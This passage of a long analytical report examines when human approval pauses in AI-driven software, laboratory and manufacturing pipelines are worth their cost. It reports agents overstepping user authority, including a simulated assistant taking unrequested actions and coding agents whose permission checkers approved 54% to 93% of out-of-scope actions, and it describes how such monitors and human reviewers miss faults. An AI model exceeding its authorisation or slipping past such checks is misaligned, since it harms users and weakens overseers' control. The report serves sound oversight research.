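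A reviewer can miss a target because they can't tell it from a harmless item (low sensitivity) or because they demand too much evidence before calling it a target (a strict criterion). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, searchers' criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "absent", while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. Radiologists and airport screeners were affected about as much as novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, a sign of publication bias. Laboratories, unlike most workplaces, also often tell people after each trial whether they were right, which strengthens the effect.

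A reviewer who has approved 200 good designs in a row can probably still recognise a bad one, but needs stronger evidence before she stops it. This complicates the gate formula, which treats the fault rate and the catch rate as independent. If an operator improves the pipeline until faults are half as common, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them, in which case the value of the pause falls by more than half.

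#### Attention over time

People also miss more during long watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948), people watched a pointer for two hours and reported when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour.

Wandering attention may also explain much of the rare-target effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between the two groups. This finding relies on self-reported lapses,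 and it fits poorly with the idea that searchers mainly shift their criterion. Both explanations, though, predict that a long run of harmless artifacts will lower the catch rate at a gate.

#### Trusting a machine's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking, both when it reports a problem and when it doesn't. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, these participants missed it far more often than those who had only the instruments.

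Reviewers can also miss defects when an agent's work passes its automatic tests. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each worked on six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, participants found and fixed only 28% of these defects in the first round. They fixed 51% in the second round, after seeing how their first solutions turned out.

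Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had caught the defect. When they missed it and rated their confidence, they chose four or five out of five 79% of the time. Skill was a better indicator. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

The study also suggests that alertness may fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a defect that made the checks visibly fail, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but the result gives little reason to expect that one visible failure will keep a reviewer alert for the rest of the day.

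### When people do better

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a higher catch rate. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

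The contrast with 13.6% is large, but the tasks were very different. More than a third of the assistant's actions were out of bounds, so participants were not looking for rare events. Each prompt described the action in plain language, and people needed no technical training to understand what it meant to read private messages or buy a lounge pass. The session was also short. Blocking rates varied widely between actions, from 12% for telephoning the airport to confirm a flight to 79% for announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Some participants may have welcomed the phone call, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake.

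Neither Yan nor Dissanayake and colleagues repeated Anthropic's design, and their results don't confirm its exact figure. Across the three experiments, human catch rates ranged from 5% to about 60%, depending on the task and conditions. An operator therefore can't apply a single catch rate for human review at all four transitions.

### The case against relying on the classifier

The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Catching more of them also means blocking more ordinary actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version with two steps. The first step, a fast filter, missed 6.6% of a set of real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second step reviewed the flagged actions more slowly, which reduced the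 share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Because the set contained only 52 overstepping actions, the true miss rate for the two steps together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but mistook something the user had said earlier for consent. For example, a request to clean up a proposed change does not give permission to overwrite the project's history.

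Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Independent results on ordinary tasks are much less favourable. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the checkers in three coding agents, including Claude Code, approved 54% to 93% of actions outside the user's authority. Most of these actions broke limits that the user's request had not mentioned, whereas the commands in Anthropic's experiment were obviously dangerous.

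Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its engineers wrote that switching to the earlier version of the classifier was arguably a step backwards for someone who already checked every action carefully. The 1,053-tester study doesn't show whether such a person would do better than the classifier, because it tested people in conditions that discourage care. It is strong evidence for replacing a stream of routine prompts with an automated check, but not for removing a person from a rare and serious decision.

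### Fewer pauses, with better material

The number of pauses changes how well each one works. In the worked example, a pause was worthwhile only if the catch rate was above 14%. Under the same assumptions, prompting a human would be worthwhile at the 17% that testers managed early in a session, but not at the 5% they managed after 50 prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of a reviewer who tires, not from measurements of real people. In the model, sending the reviewer more actions beyond a certain point makes the system less safe, because routine actions use up the attention needed for dangerous ones.

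Cutting the number of prompts doesn't always help. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight harmless actions and left participants to judge the other ten, including all seven that went too far. They blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the people who judged all 18 actions. Perhaps 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone. Fewer pauses will probably help most in pipelines that now ask for approval dozens of times a day.

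What the reviewer sees may matter as much. Prompts often show a command instead of its effect, and a short command can start a script that does almost anything. A chemist who has to approve a robot protocol by its file name has the same problem. She could check a list of the reagents, quantities and temperatures that showed the changes from the last approved run. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were also less likely to approve risky actions, such as destructive commands or changes to production settings. The survey can't show whether inspecting changes made developers more careful, since those who were already careful may have been more likely to inspect them.

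Yang and colleagues retested automated checkers on the same recorded actions after adding a sentence to the user's request stating which objects the agent was allowed to touch. For actions that had broken unstated limits, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false holds fell as well. Giving the checkers a stronger model did not reliably help. A reviewer at any of the four transitions therefore needs both the artifact and the limits of the job, such as which materials the pipeline may use or which machines it may control.

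*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) notes that in earlier work, forcing searchers to wait before answering did not eliminate their tendency to miss rare targets. The researchers instead planted extra targets among the real displays and told people afterwards where each one had been. Searchers then found more of the real targets, but only when the planted ones resembled them. Airports already do something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of luggage. But in breast screening, planted cases did no better than having two people read each scan, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets also increased false alarms.

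Even if planted faults don't make reviewers more alert, they let an operator measure the catch rate at each gate instead of relying on one from a coding study. A hundred planted faults would give an estimate accurate to within about ten percentage points. The operator has to make sure a planted fault can do no damage if the reviewer approves it. This is easy with a drawing or a line of code, but much harder with a live chemical or a finished engine.

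## What waiting for approval costs

The catch rate determines how much a pause saves. Most of a pause's cost comes from delay, which the worked example included in a flat $600 per artifact. In practice, the cost varies with how busy the reviewer is, what sits idle during the wait, and how much good the artifact would do if it were already in use.

Most of the delay often comes before the reviewer starts reading. A chemist may need only 15 minutes to check a robot protocol that has been in her inbox since the previous evening. Meanwhile, the robot is idle, and a half-made compound may start to decompose. People also adapt to slow reviews by submitting changes in batches, which makes each release bigger.

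### Why queues grow so fast

The time an artifact spends in a queue depends on the reviewer's utilisation, u, which is the share of working time that reviews take up. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait before a review starts is:

average wait = average review time × u / (1 − u)

At 80% utilisation the average artifact waits for 4 review times, and at 95% it waits for 19.

The formula follows from how long a new artifact waits in the queue. Its wait is the number of artifacts ahead of it multiplied by the review time. On average, that number is the arrival rate multiplied by the total time each artifact spends at the gate, both waiting and under review. Since the arrival rate multiplied by the review time is u, the wait equals u × (wait + review time). Solving for the wait gives the formula.

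For a reviewer who works an eight-hour day and takes 15 minutes per review, the results are:

| Utilisation | Artifacts per day | Average wait (working hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 15 minutes |
| 80% | about 26 | 1 hour |
| 90% | about 29 | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 95% | about 30 | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 99% | about 32 | 24 hours 45 minutes |

The model assumes that one reviewer takes artifacts in order, that artifacts arrive at random, and that some reviews take much longer than others. If every review took exactly 15 minutes, the waits would be half as long. Waits are longer when artifacts arrive in bursts, such as when an agent hands over a whole night's work at 9 a.m.

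Developers who write changes by hand can submit only a limited number a day, but an agent can produce more at any hour with little extra work. Suppose one reviewer can handle 32 changes a day. When a team submits 16 a day, each waits 15 minutes on average. If agents let the team submit 30, the average wait rises to 3 hours 45 minutes. At 32, the queue grows without limit.

Corrected work that comes back for another review adds to the reviewer's load. If first submissions fill 95% of a reviewer's time and one review in 20 leads to a resubmission, the total load is 100%.

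Each extra artifact also delays the ones behind it. At 80% utilisation, one more artifact adds about 24 review times of waiting across the whole queue, or 6 hours in this example. At 95% it adds about 400, or 100 hours, and less than 5 of those hours are its own wait. An operator with an overloaded reviewer can therefore cut waiting a lot by taking even a few harmless artifacts out of the queue.

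Adding a second reviewer cuts the average wait by far more than half. If one reviewer is busy 95% of the time and requests wait an average of 4 hours 45 minutes, having a second person share the same queue reduces the average to under five minutes. Each reviewer then has no reviews to do for about half the day. A manager who sees that time as wasted and fills it with more reviews will bring the long waits back.

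Reviewers can also shorten the queue by reading less carefully, but then they catch fewer errors. Fortune (2026) reports a case in which an AI assistant's code looked valid but rested on faulty assumptions about the company's system. The code might have passed a quick review, but it would have taken down the production database.

### A laboratory waiting for its reviewer

In a self-driving laboratory, each experiment depends on the results of the last, so a pause inside the loop delays everything after it. Suppose a cycle takes 2 hours and a review takes 24 hours from request to release. Adding a review to every cycle makes each cycle take 26 hours, 13 times as long. A campaign of 50 cycles then lasts about 54 days instead of about four. A single review for the whole campaign adds 24 hours to the 100 hours of experiments, an increase of 24%.

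| Reviews in a 50-cycle campaign | Total time | Share of time the robot works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 hours | 100% |
| One per campaign | 124 hours | 81% |
| One every ten cycles | 220 hours | 45% |
| One every cycle | 1,300 hours | 8% |

If the laboratory costs $100 an hour whether or not it runs, the idle time costs $2,400 with one review and $120,000 with fifty.

Reviewers spend very little of this delay reading. If a reviewer could always answer within 15 minutes, checking all 50 cycles would add 12.5 hours, about half the delay of the single 24-hour review. But someone would have to be on call for nearly five days, and reviewing a long run of similar protocols would probably lower the catch rate.

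An operator could keep the robot busy by rotating among 13 campaigns, with 12 waiting while one runs. But each campaign would still take 54 days, and the reviewer would get a request every two hours around the clock.

Another option is to run more experiments per cycle. If Seifrid and colleagues had run their 192 reactions in four batches of 48 instead of 24 batches of eight, four reviews would have been enough. But the software could then have adjusted its plan only three times instead of 23, and a mistake in one protocol could have ruined 48 reactions instead of eight.

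Some materials decompose while they wait for approval. If an intermediate compound has a half-life of 12 hours, three-quarters of it will decompose during a 24-hour review. The chemist would then release a sample that no longer matches the analysis she read. The laboratory can avoid this by pausing while the reagents are still in their containers, or once the compound has reached a stable form.

### Benefits that arrive late

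Holding a sound artifact postpones whatever good it would do. While a security fix waits for approval, for example, attackers can keep using the flaw. If an unpatched flaw has a 0.5% chance each day of causing a $1 million loss, the expected cost of delay is $5,000 a day. In the earlier example, a reviewer with an 89% catch rate avoided an average loss of $4,450 per artifact. If reviewing the fix also avoids $4,450 on average, a review that takes longer than about 21 hours costs more than it saves, even before counting the reviewer's time.

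Many organisations have a faster route for urgent changes. For *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, analysed more than a million changes that firms had made to their live systems in 2019. The main sample of 23 firms made over 33,000 emergency changes, for which they sped up or shortened some of the usual checks. On average, 1.5% of these caused a new incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. This doesn't prove that the usual checks are useless. The FCA points out that a failed fix might not have counted as a new incident if the firm already had one open for the same problem. Engineers may also take more care in an emergency.

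### Whether formal approval makes software safer

The main evidence on approval boards comes from DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud that surveys people who build and run software. Its *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) drew on six years of data from more than 31,000 professionals and used cluster analysis to sort teams into low, medium, high and elite performers. The questions about approval were new that year, so fewer people answered them.

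DORA (2019) found that respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisations required someone outside the team to approve significant changes, either a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee that authorises and schedules changes). It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower share of failed changes, but more approvals were associated with slower delivery and larger, less frequent releases.

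The figure of 2.6 partly reflects how DORA defines performance. Its measures include how quickly and how often a team delivers changes, so a slow board lowers a team's score even if it prevents failures. The result for failed changes avoids this problem and is more important. *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim's book about the same research programme, concluded that approval by an outside body was worse than having no approval process at all.

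Larger releases are riskier because they are more likely to include a bad change and harder to repair. Suppose a board meets every two weeks and releases 40 changes at once, each with a 1.6% chance of causing an incident. If the chances are independent, 48% of releases will contain at least one bad change. Releasing the changes one at a time would cause the same number of incidents on average, but after a combined release, engineers have to search 40 changes for the cause, and if they undo the whole release they also lose the sound ones.

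The FCA's review relied on firms' records of changes and incidents, so it is a useful check on a survey. It also found fewer problems at firms that released smaller changes more often. Boards in the sample approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none during the year. Of nearly 68,000 major changes, 3.8% led to an incident, more than twice the rate for all changes.

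A 90% approval rate isn't enough to work out a board's catch rate. Suppose a board reviews 100 major changes and rejects 10, and 3.8% of the 90 it approves (about 3) then cause an incident. The board caught about 75% of the faulty changes if all 10 it rejected were faulty, and none if all 10 were sound. A board that never rejects anything catches no faults at the meeting itself.

The faults that get through can be serious. Changes were the root cause of only 7.4% of the incidents that customers noticed, but of 24% of those that firms classed as high severity. This suggests that the loss from a bad change (L in the gate formula) is unusually high, which makes a good review more valuable, but it isn't evidence that the existing boards provide one.

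#### What the correlations can't settle

Neither study shows what would happen if a company abolished its board. Companies with old, fragile systems may have more failures and also be more likely to set up boards. A serious outage may also prompt managers to create one, in which case the failure led to the review. If boards do prevent failures but mostly exist in companies with riskier systems, the two effects could cancel out, and DORA would find no correlation.

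The FCA's figures show how easily such data can mislead. Major changes generally get the most scrutiny and fail the most often, but that doesn't mean the scrutiny makes them fail. People at the FCA's workshops blamed the complexity of these changes and the difficulty of splitting them up. The review also found fewer incidents at firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for longer. This is evidence against the idea that oversight is pure waste, but it is weak too, because the review covered only 23 firms.

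DORA still recommends that another member of the team approve every change before it joins the shared code, alongside automated tests. This is also a mandatory pause, but it comes earlier and the reviewer is better informed. The DORA results are therefore evidence about who should review a change and when, not about how a pipeline would perform without review.

#### Boards that coordinate or deter

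Defenders of boards reply that boards do more than reject bad changes. *The New Change Management*, from the technology research firm Forrester, lists coordination between teams and a record for auditors among the legitimate aims. The FCA suggests that many boards act more as "flight control" than as a check on quality. If two teams plan to alter the same database on the same night, a board can prevent an outage by moving one of them to the next day, even if both changes are sound and it approves both.

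A board may also deter bad changes before they reach it, because an engineer who expects hard questions may run more tests or withdraw a weak proposal. A very effective board could therefore approve almost everything it sees, so a high approval rate doesn't show that the board approves changes without scrutiny. Counting the changes that engineers withdrew or repaired beforehand could help separate the two cases. Randomly assigning medium-risk changes to review by either the board or a colleague, then comparing the incidents that follow, would be more convincing.

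Neither reply justifies sending every change to a board, though both are plausible. Forrester's own research found that effective change management was associated with better availability, while sending every change to the board, regardless of risk, had no correlation with availability, business results or failed changes. Much coordination needs only notice and time to object, as at a witness point. DORA similarly says in its guidance that boards are good at announcing changes but may be too far from the work to understand the effects of those changes.

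### Amazon's outages in March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, Amazon reportedly lost 120,000 orders to a fault on 2 March that showed shoppers the wrong delivery times, and another 6.3 million to an outage on 5 March. The outage lasted nearly six hours and stopped customers from buying anything, according to heise's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*.

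News outlets and Amazon disagree about what the company did next. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* summarises a Financial Times report of a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that these engineers did not need this approval. Canadian Occupational Safety, drawing on other outlets' reports of internal documents, describes a 90-day programme covering about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers changing those systems had to get additional approvals, document their work more fully and pass automated checks. This programme would be consistent with Amazon's denial if it applied to all changes to those systems, not just AI-assisted ones.

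AI's part in the outages is also disputed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon replied publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls this a user error and blames its own systems for letting the error spread so far.

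If Amazon's account is right, senior sign-off might not have prevented that incident. The reviewer would have seen the engineer's change but not necessarily the wiki page behind it, and to catch the problem she would have had to know that the page was out of date.

Sign-off also depends on having enough senior engineers. Amazon had laid off about 14,000 corporate workers the previous October, mostly middle managers, and another 16,000 in January. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* noted that the company wanted more oversight from fewer people. Some developers told the Financial Times that critical incidents had increased since the cuts, but Amazon denies any connection. The number of code reviewers among those who left isn't public, but even small losses can matter. If five senior engineers each use 80% of their review time and one leaves, the other four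 must use all of theirs, leaving no time to clear a backlog. Limiting extra approvals to 335 critical systems for 90 days would strain reviewers much less than a permanent rule for all AI-assisted changes.

Amazon does not appear to have published any results, such as how many faults the extra reviews caught, how long changes waited or whether severe incidents became less common. In June, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argued that human approval isn't necessarily the gold standard because people are inconsistent, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. He was talking about AI oversight in general and did not assess the March measures.

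In October, Terkowitz (2026) published a memo to Amazon's software engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The memo calls counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed measures because they are disconnected from what matters. By that standard, the number of approvals completed during the 90 days would not show whether the programme worked. A better test would compare severe incidents on the 335 systems before, during and after the programme with those on similar systems outside it, and weigh any improvement against the time changes spent waiting for approval.

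## Pausing at the design stage

When the pipeline pauses after design, the reviewer can examine the goal, the constraints, the artifact's predicted properties and the proposed method of making it. The goal and constraints are often the most useful to read because they apply to every artifact that follows, whereas a predicted property applies to only one. The reviewer also has to decide how far to trust the calculation behind each prediction.

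In *MADDIE*, Liu, Averly and colleagues (2026) asked a team of AI agents for 100 candidate drug molecules against each of 50 protein targets, all on a computer. Each molecule had to meet eight requirements, including ones on binding strength, mutation risk and whether software could find a way to synthesise it. Another requirement limited the predicted probability that a molecule would block hERG, a channel in heart muscle, because blocking it can cause dangerous heart rhythms. The limit was 96%, so a molecule at 95% would pass. The thresholds came from drugs already on the market, which makes them realistic, but a pharmacologist might want a stricter limit for a new painkiller. She could spot the problem by reading one line of the specification, and correcting it would change the whole list of up to 5,000 molecules.

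A mistaken goal can waste a whole batch of designs. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes campaigns in which Anthropic's models designed small proteins to attach to 16 targets. People chose the targets and placed the synthesis orders but made none of the design decisions in between. One target, a growth factor called mature GDF-8, clumped together during testing, so the 120 designs against it gave no usable result. Removing that target at the start would have prevented this waste, but a reviewer would have had to know about the risk beforehand, because the clumping appeared only in the laboratory.

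### How engineers and chemists review a design

Manufacturers often combine a design review with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers list how each part of the design could fail, the cause and effect of each failure, and which existing check would reveal it. They score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.

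Suppose engineers are reviewing a 3D-printed rocket engine with narrow cooling channels. Leftover metal powder could block a channel, and the wall beside it would burn through. They might score this 9 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 7 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 252. Wider channels could cut the likelihood score to 2, and a flow test on each engine could cut the detection score to 3, which would lower the product to 54. If a program such as Noyron generates the geometry, engineers can add the wider channels to its rules and so correct every later engine.

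The three scores roughly correspond to L, p and the miss rate of later checks in the gate formula. But they are rankings, so their product isn't an expected loss. A catastrophic failure that is rare and easy to detect (10 × 2 × 2 = 40) ranks below a nuisance with moderate scores (4 × 5 × 5 = 100). In 2019, a joint handbook from the American and German car industries replaced the product with a table of priorities that gives severity the most weight.

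A Fagan inspection, which Michael Fagan developed at IBM in the 1970s, is a formal procedure for finding defects in software requirements, designs, and code. Inspectors with assigned roles read the document alone, then meet to go through it and record defects. The author corrects the defects, and someone checks the corrections. For a coding agent, the equivalent document is the plan it presents before it starts editing. Claude Code's users already reject plans far more often than single actions.

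In a chemistry laboratory, a colleague or safety officer reads the protocol for a new reaction before anyone runs it. She checks how much heat the reaction could release, whether gas could build up in a closed vessel, which materials must stay apart, and what happens if the cooling fails. For a self-driving laboratory, she can review the set of possible experiments instead of each one. In the laser-molecule laboratory, she could feasibly check the 116 building blocks and the shared reaction conditions, but not a million possible products. But a finished molecule can be toxic even if its building blocks are not, so this review can't replace a check on the molecules the software selects.

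### What inspections find and how long they take

*A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) draws on 68 papers about finding software defects. Inspections caught an average of 34% of the defects present, with a median of 30% and a range of 8.5% to 92.7%. At the illustrative costs used earlier, the average inspection would gain about $1,000 per artifact, while the least effective would lose about $270.

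Testing caught about half the defects on average, but it can't start until there is something to run. Inspections and tests also miss different kinds of defects. In the one study that Wagner found with figures by defect type, inspections missed 53% of interface defects, where parts of a program fail to fit together, while functional tests missed 69%. For control defects, where the program takes the wrong path, inspections missed 57% and functional tests missed 33%. Two inspections may therefore be more likely to miss the same defects than an inspection followed by a test.

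Inspecting a design took an average of 8.75 staff-hours per thousand lines of code, compared with 13.2 for inspecting the code itself. Wagner suggests that designs are easier to understand because they are more abstract. Each inspection at Hewlett-Packard took another 2.5 hours for planning and a kick-off. According to published guidelines, the best reading speed is about one 300-word page an hour, though researchers know little about how much people miss when they read faster.

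At these inspection speeds, reviewing what governs many artifacts is more efficient than reviewing each one. The protein campaigns ran on a prompt of about 16,000 words, which would take roughly 53 hours to inspect at one page an hour, or just over two minutes for each of the 1,440 designs delivered. By contrast, inspecting all the code in the million-line product that Lopopolo's team built would take about 13,200 staff-hours, or seven years of one person's working time.

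### The dispute over late fixes

The usual argument for an early pause is that faults cost much more to fix later. Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American contractor TRW, collected data from large 1970s projects at TRW, IBM and elsewhere. In *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), he reported that fixing a requirements fault after delivery could cost about 100 times as much as fixing it while the team was writing the requirements. For smaller projects, the ratio was closer to five.

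Wagner's averages also rise from stage to stage, but less steeply:

| Where the team found the defect | Average staff-hours to fix it |
|---|---|
| Requirements review | 1.1 |
| Design review | 2.3 |
| Code review | 2.7 |
| Unit test | 3.5 |
| Integration test | 5.4 |
| System test | 8.4 |
| In use | 27 |

The last figure excludes two outliers and is 57 with them included. These averages come from different studies of different defects, and a defect that every review and test missed may be a hard one. The design figure is based on four data points, and its median (0.83 hours) is lower than the median for requirements (1.1 hours).

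*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies et al., 2016) tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Resolving an issue in a later phase did not take consistently or substantially more effort than resolving one soon after it was introduced. The paper concluded that the effect may occur only in certain kinds of projects and may partly be a relic of older ways of working.

This is better evidence than Boehm's about recent software, but the teams all used the Team Software Process, a disciplined method in which engineers inspect their work early and log the time they spend on defects. That discipline may have kept late fixes quick. So the study doesn't show that a team can drop design review without spending more time on fixes later, though it does make a general multiplier of 100 hard to defend.

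The dispute is also about repair effort, which is only part of the loss in the gate formula. A one-line error in a payment system may take ten minutes to correct at any point in the project, yet cost millions if customers find it first. For a coding agent, the case for a design pause therefore depends mainly on how much harm a fault could do and whether a later gate would stop it. In manufacturing, by contrast, the repair itself becomes more expensive once the part exists, however disciplined the design team was.

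Early inspection can save labour even with a modest rise in effort. Inspectors in Wagner's survey found an average of 1.87 defects per staff-hour, or about one every half-hour. With 2.3 hours for the fix, each defect takes less than three hours, compared with 27 for a defect found in use. Many defects never cause a failure, though, so on these figures the inspection saves labour only if at least one in ten of the defects it finds would otherwise have surfaced in use. A later test that catches some of them with less labour would raise that threshold.

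### Reviewing designs that will never work

The main objection to a design pause is that reviewers can spend time on designs that are later discarded. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that its general-purpose models could design proteins using reasoning and code. The laboratory figures come from *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound their target.

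If a person had spent an hour on each of those designs, 287 of the 322 hours would have gone to proteins that did not bind. She could not have picked out the failures from the designs alone, because all of them had already passed a software screen.

Better scoring helps identify designs that will bind, but many top-ranked designs still fail. Before its campaigns, Anthropic tested scoring methods on 3,532 earlier designs, of which 391 had bound. It compared the methods by average precision, which is 1 if every binder ranks above every non-binder and roughly equals the share of binders (about 0.11 here) if the order is random. The best combination of models reached 0.66. In the campaigns themselves, only 49% of the designs that Claude ranked first for a target bound it.

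Success rates are not always low, however. Claude's designs bound 27% of the time overall, but never for one target. *Latent-X* (2025) reports 10–64% for small binding proteins, depending on the target, and the research organisation Biohub reports 36–88%. In OpenAI's second experiment, the models rewrote parts of antibodies and nanobodies (small antibody fragments) instead of designing a new protein, and 66–70% of the results bound, a much higher rate than in its first experiment. An operator needs the success rate for the particular task to know how much review is wasted.

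A failed design can still be dangerous to make, for example if its synthesis produces a toxic gas. But if the harm requires the artifact to work, a low success rate reduces the value of an early review. In the earlier example, with an 89% catch rate, a pause was worth its cost if more than one artifact in 640 had a serious fault. If only 10.9% of faulty designs would work well enough to cause the $500,000 loss, the expected loss per faulty design falls to $54,500 and the break-even rate rises to about one in 70. Reviewing only the shortlist instead of everything the software generates, or waiting until the artifact has passed a safe test, would save time.

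The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that someone has to make and evaluate an AI-generated biological design to find out whether it is useful, or whether predictions about its risks are right. Waiting for that test makes sense for a protein that might fail to bind. For the most dangerous designs, such as a virus that might spread, a reviewer would want to prevent the test, so the pause shouldn't wait for the results.

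### Where US policy draws the line

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) places the pause at the stage when researchers plan to make or modify an organism. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment, and that could seriously harm society. An independent body must review any research that could have such a result before the government funds it.

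A proposal to create or modify such an agent falls under the policy even if the design came from a computer. The policy generally does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new forms of biological agents. The exception is work that involves an "entity of concern", which covers research in a country of concern and research outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration chose to monitor AI in biology instead of barring funds for research that uses it.

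Computational work may still get a first check. The policy counts bioinformatics as life sciences research, and institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must compare all their life sciences research with the policy's definitions, including projects paid for by others. Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight, though failing to do so may affect their eligibility for federal money later.

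The policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or of countermeasures against biological weapons, but under a footnote, such benefits should be weighed against the possible harm. Agency heads can request a faster review for research that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security, if they judge that its benefits exceed its risks.

Before the independent review, the lead scientist and a committee of at least five experts assess the experiments' risks and benefits and plan how to change them to avoid a dangerous result. The independent body should give its recommendation within 90 days where feasible, or within 30 days for an expedited review. A project has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect one with a non-trivial likelihood, so the body does not have to be certain that a design would work. This standard excludes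 outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

The policy also requires scientists to keep evaluating their work, because a single review before funding would miss a pipeline that changes direction halfway through. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. In a self-driving laboratory, someone would have to notice the change before the robot carried out the next experiment.

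The review system is still new. Agencies had until mid-October 2026 to set up the independent body and have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance. An earlier suspension of potentially dangerous federally funded research remains in force until both are in place.

Allowing computational work avoids holding up thousands of designs that nobody will make. But a design file can still be harmful, because no one can reliably get it back once someone has published or copied it. The policy includes information hazards among the serious consequences it is meant to prevent. A company without federal funding could also design a dangerous agent without any mandatory pause under this policy, and the first outsider to see the design might be the supplier that receives an order for its DNA.

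## Pausing before synthesis or build

The step after design review spends money, uses up materials or creates something hazardous. How much it puts at risk depends on the industry, so the value of pausing before it can range from very little to a lot.

In software, a developer can usually undo a merged change in a few minutes by reverting it and rebuilding the program. A pause before the build is useful mainly because it keeps faults away from users, and a later gate can often do the same. Malicious changes are an exception, because building a program can run code on the company's own machines, which may hold passwords. A malicious change can therefore do harm before anyone releases it.

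In manufacturing, starting a build commits money. A moulded plastic part needs a steel mould, and a toolmaker cuts each mould to fit one drawing. If the mould costs $60,000 and 2% of drawings contain an error that would make it useless, a check that catches 80% of these errors saves an average of $960 per mould. A 3D printer needs no mould, so if a bad print wastes $5,000 of metal and machine time, the same check saves an average of only $80 per print.

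Laboratory steps can hurt people. *ChemTriage* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can undo a physical reaction, and that a degraded reagent or inadequate cooling can ruin a run, damage equipment or cause a severe accident. Even a successful run can leave a toxic product that someone has to store or destroy. A living organism is worse in this respect because it can multiply, so making only a little doesn't limit exposure.

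A laboratory has to check whether it can carry out a recipe safely with the materials it has, and whether anyone should make the product at all. It can do much of the first check from its own records. For synthetic DNA, an outside supplier can do the second.

### Checking a recipe against the laboratory's records

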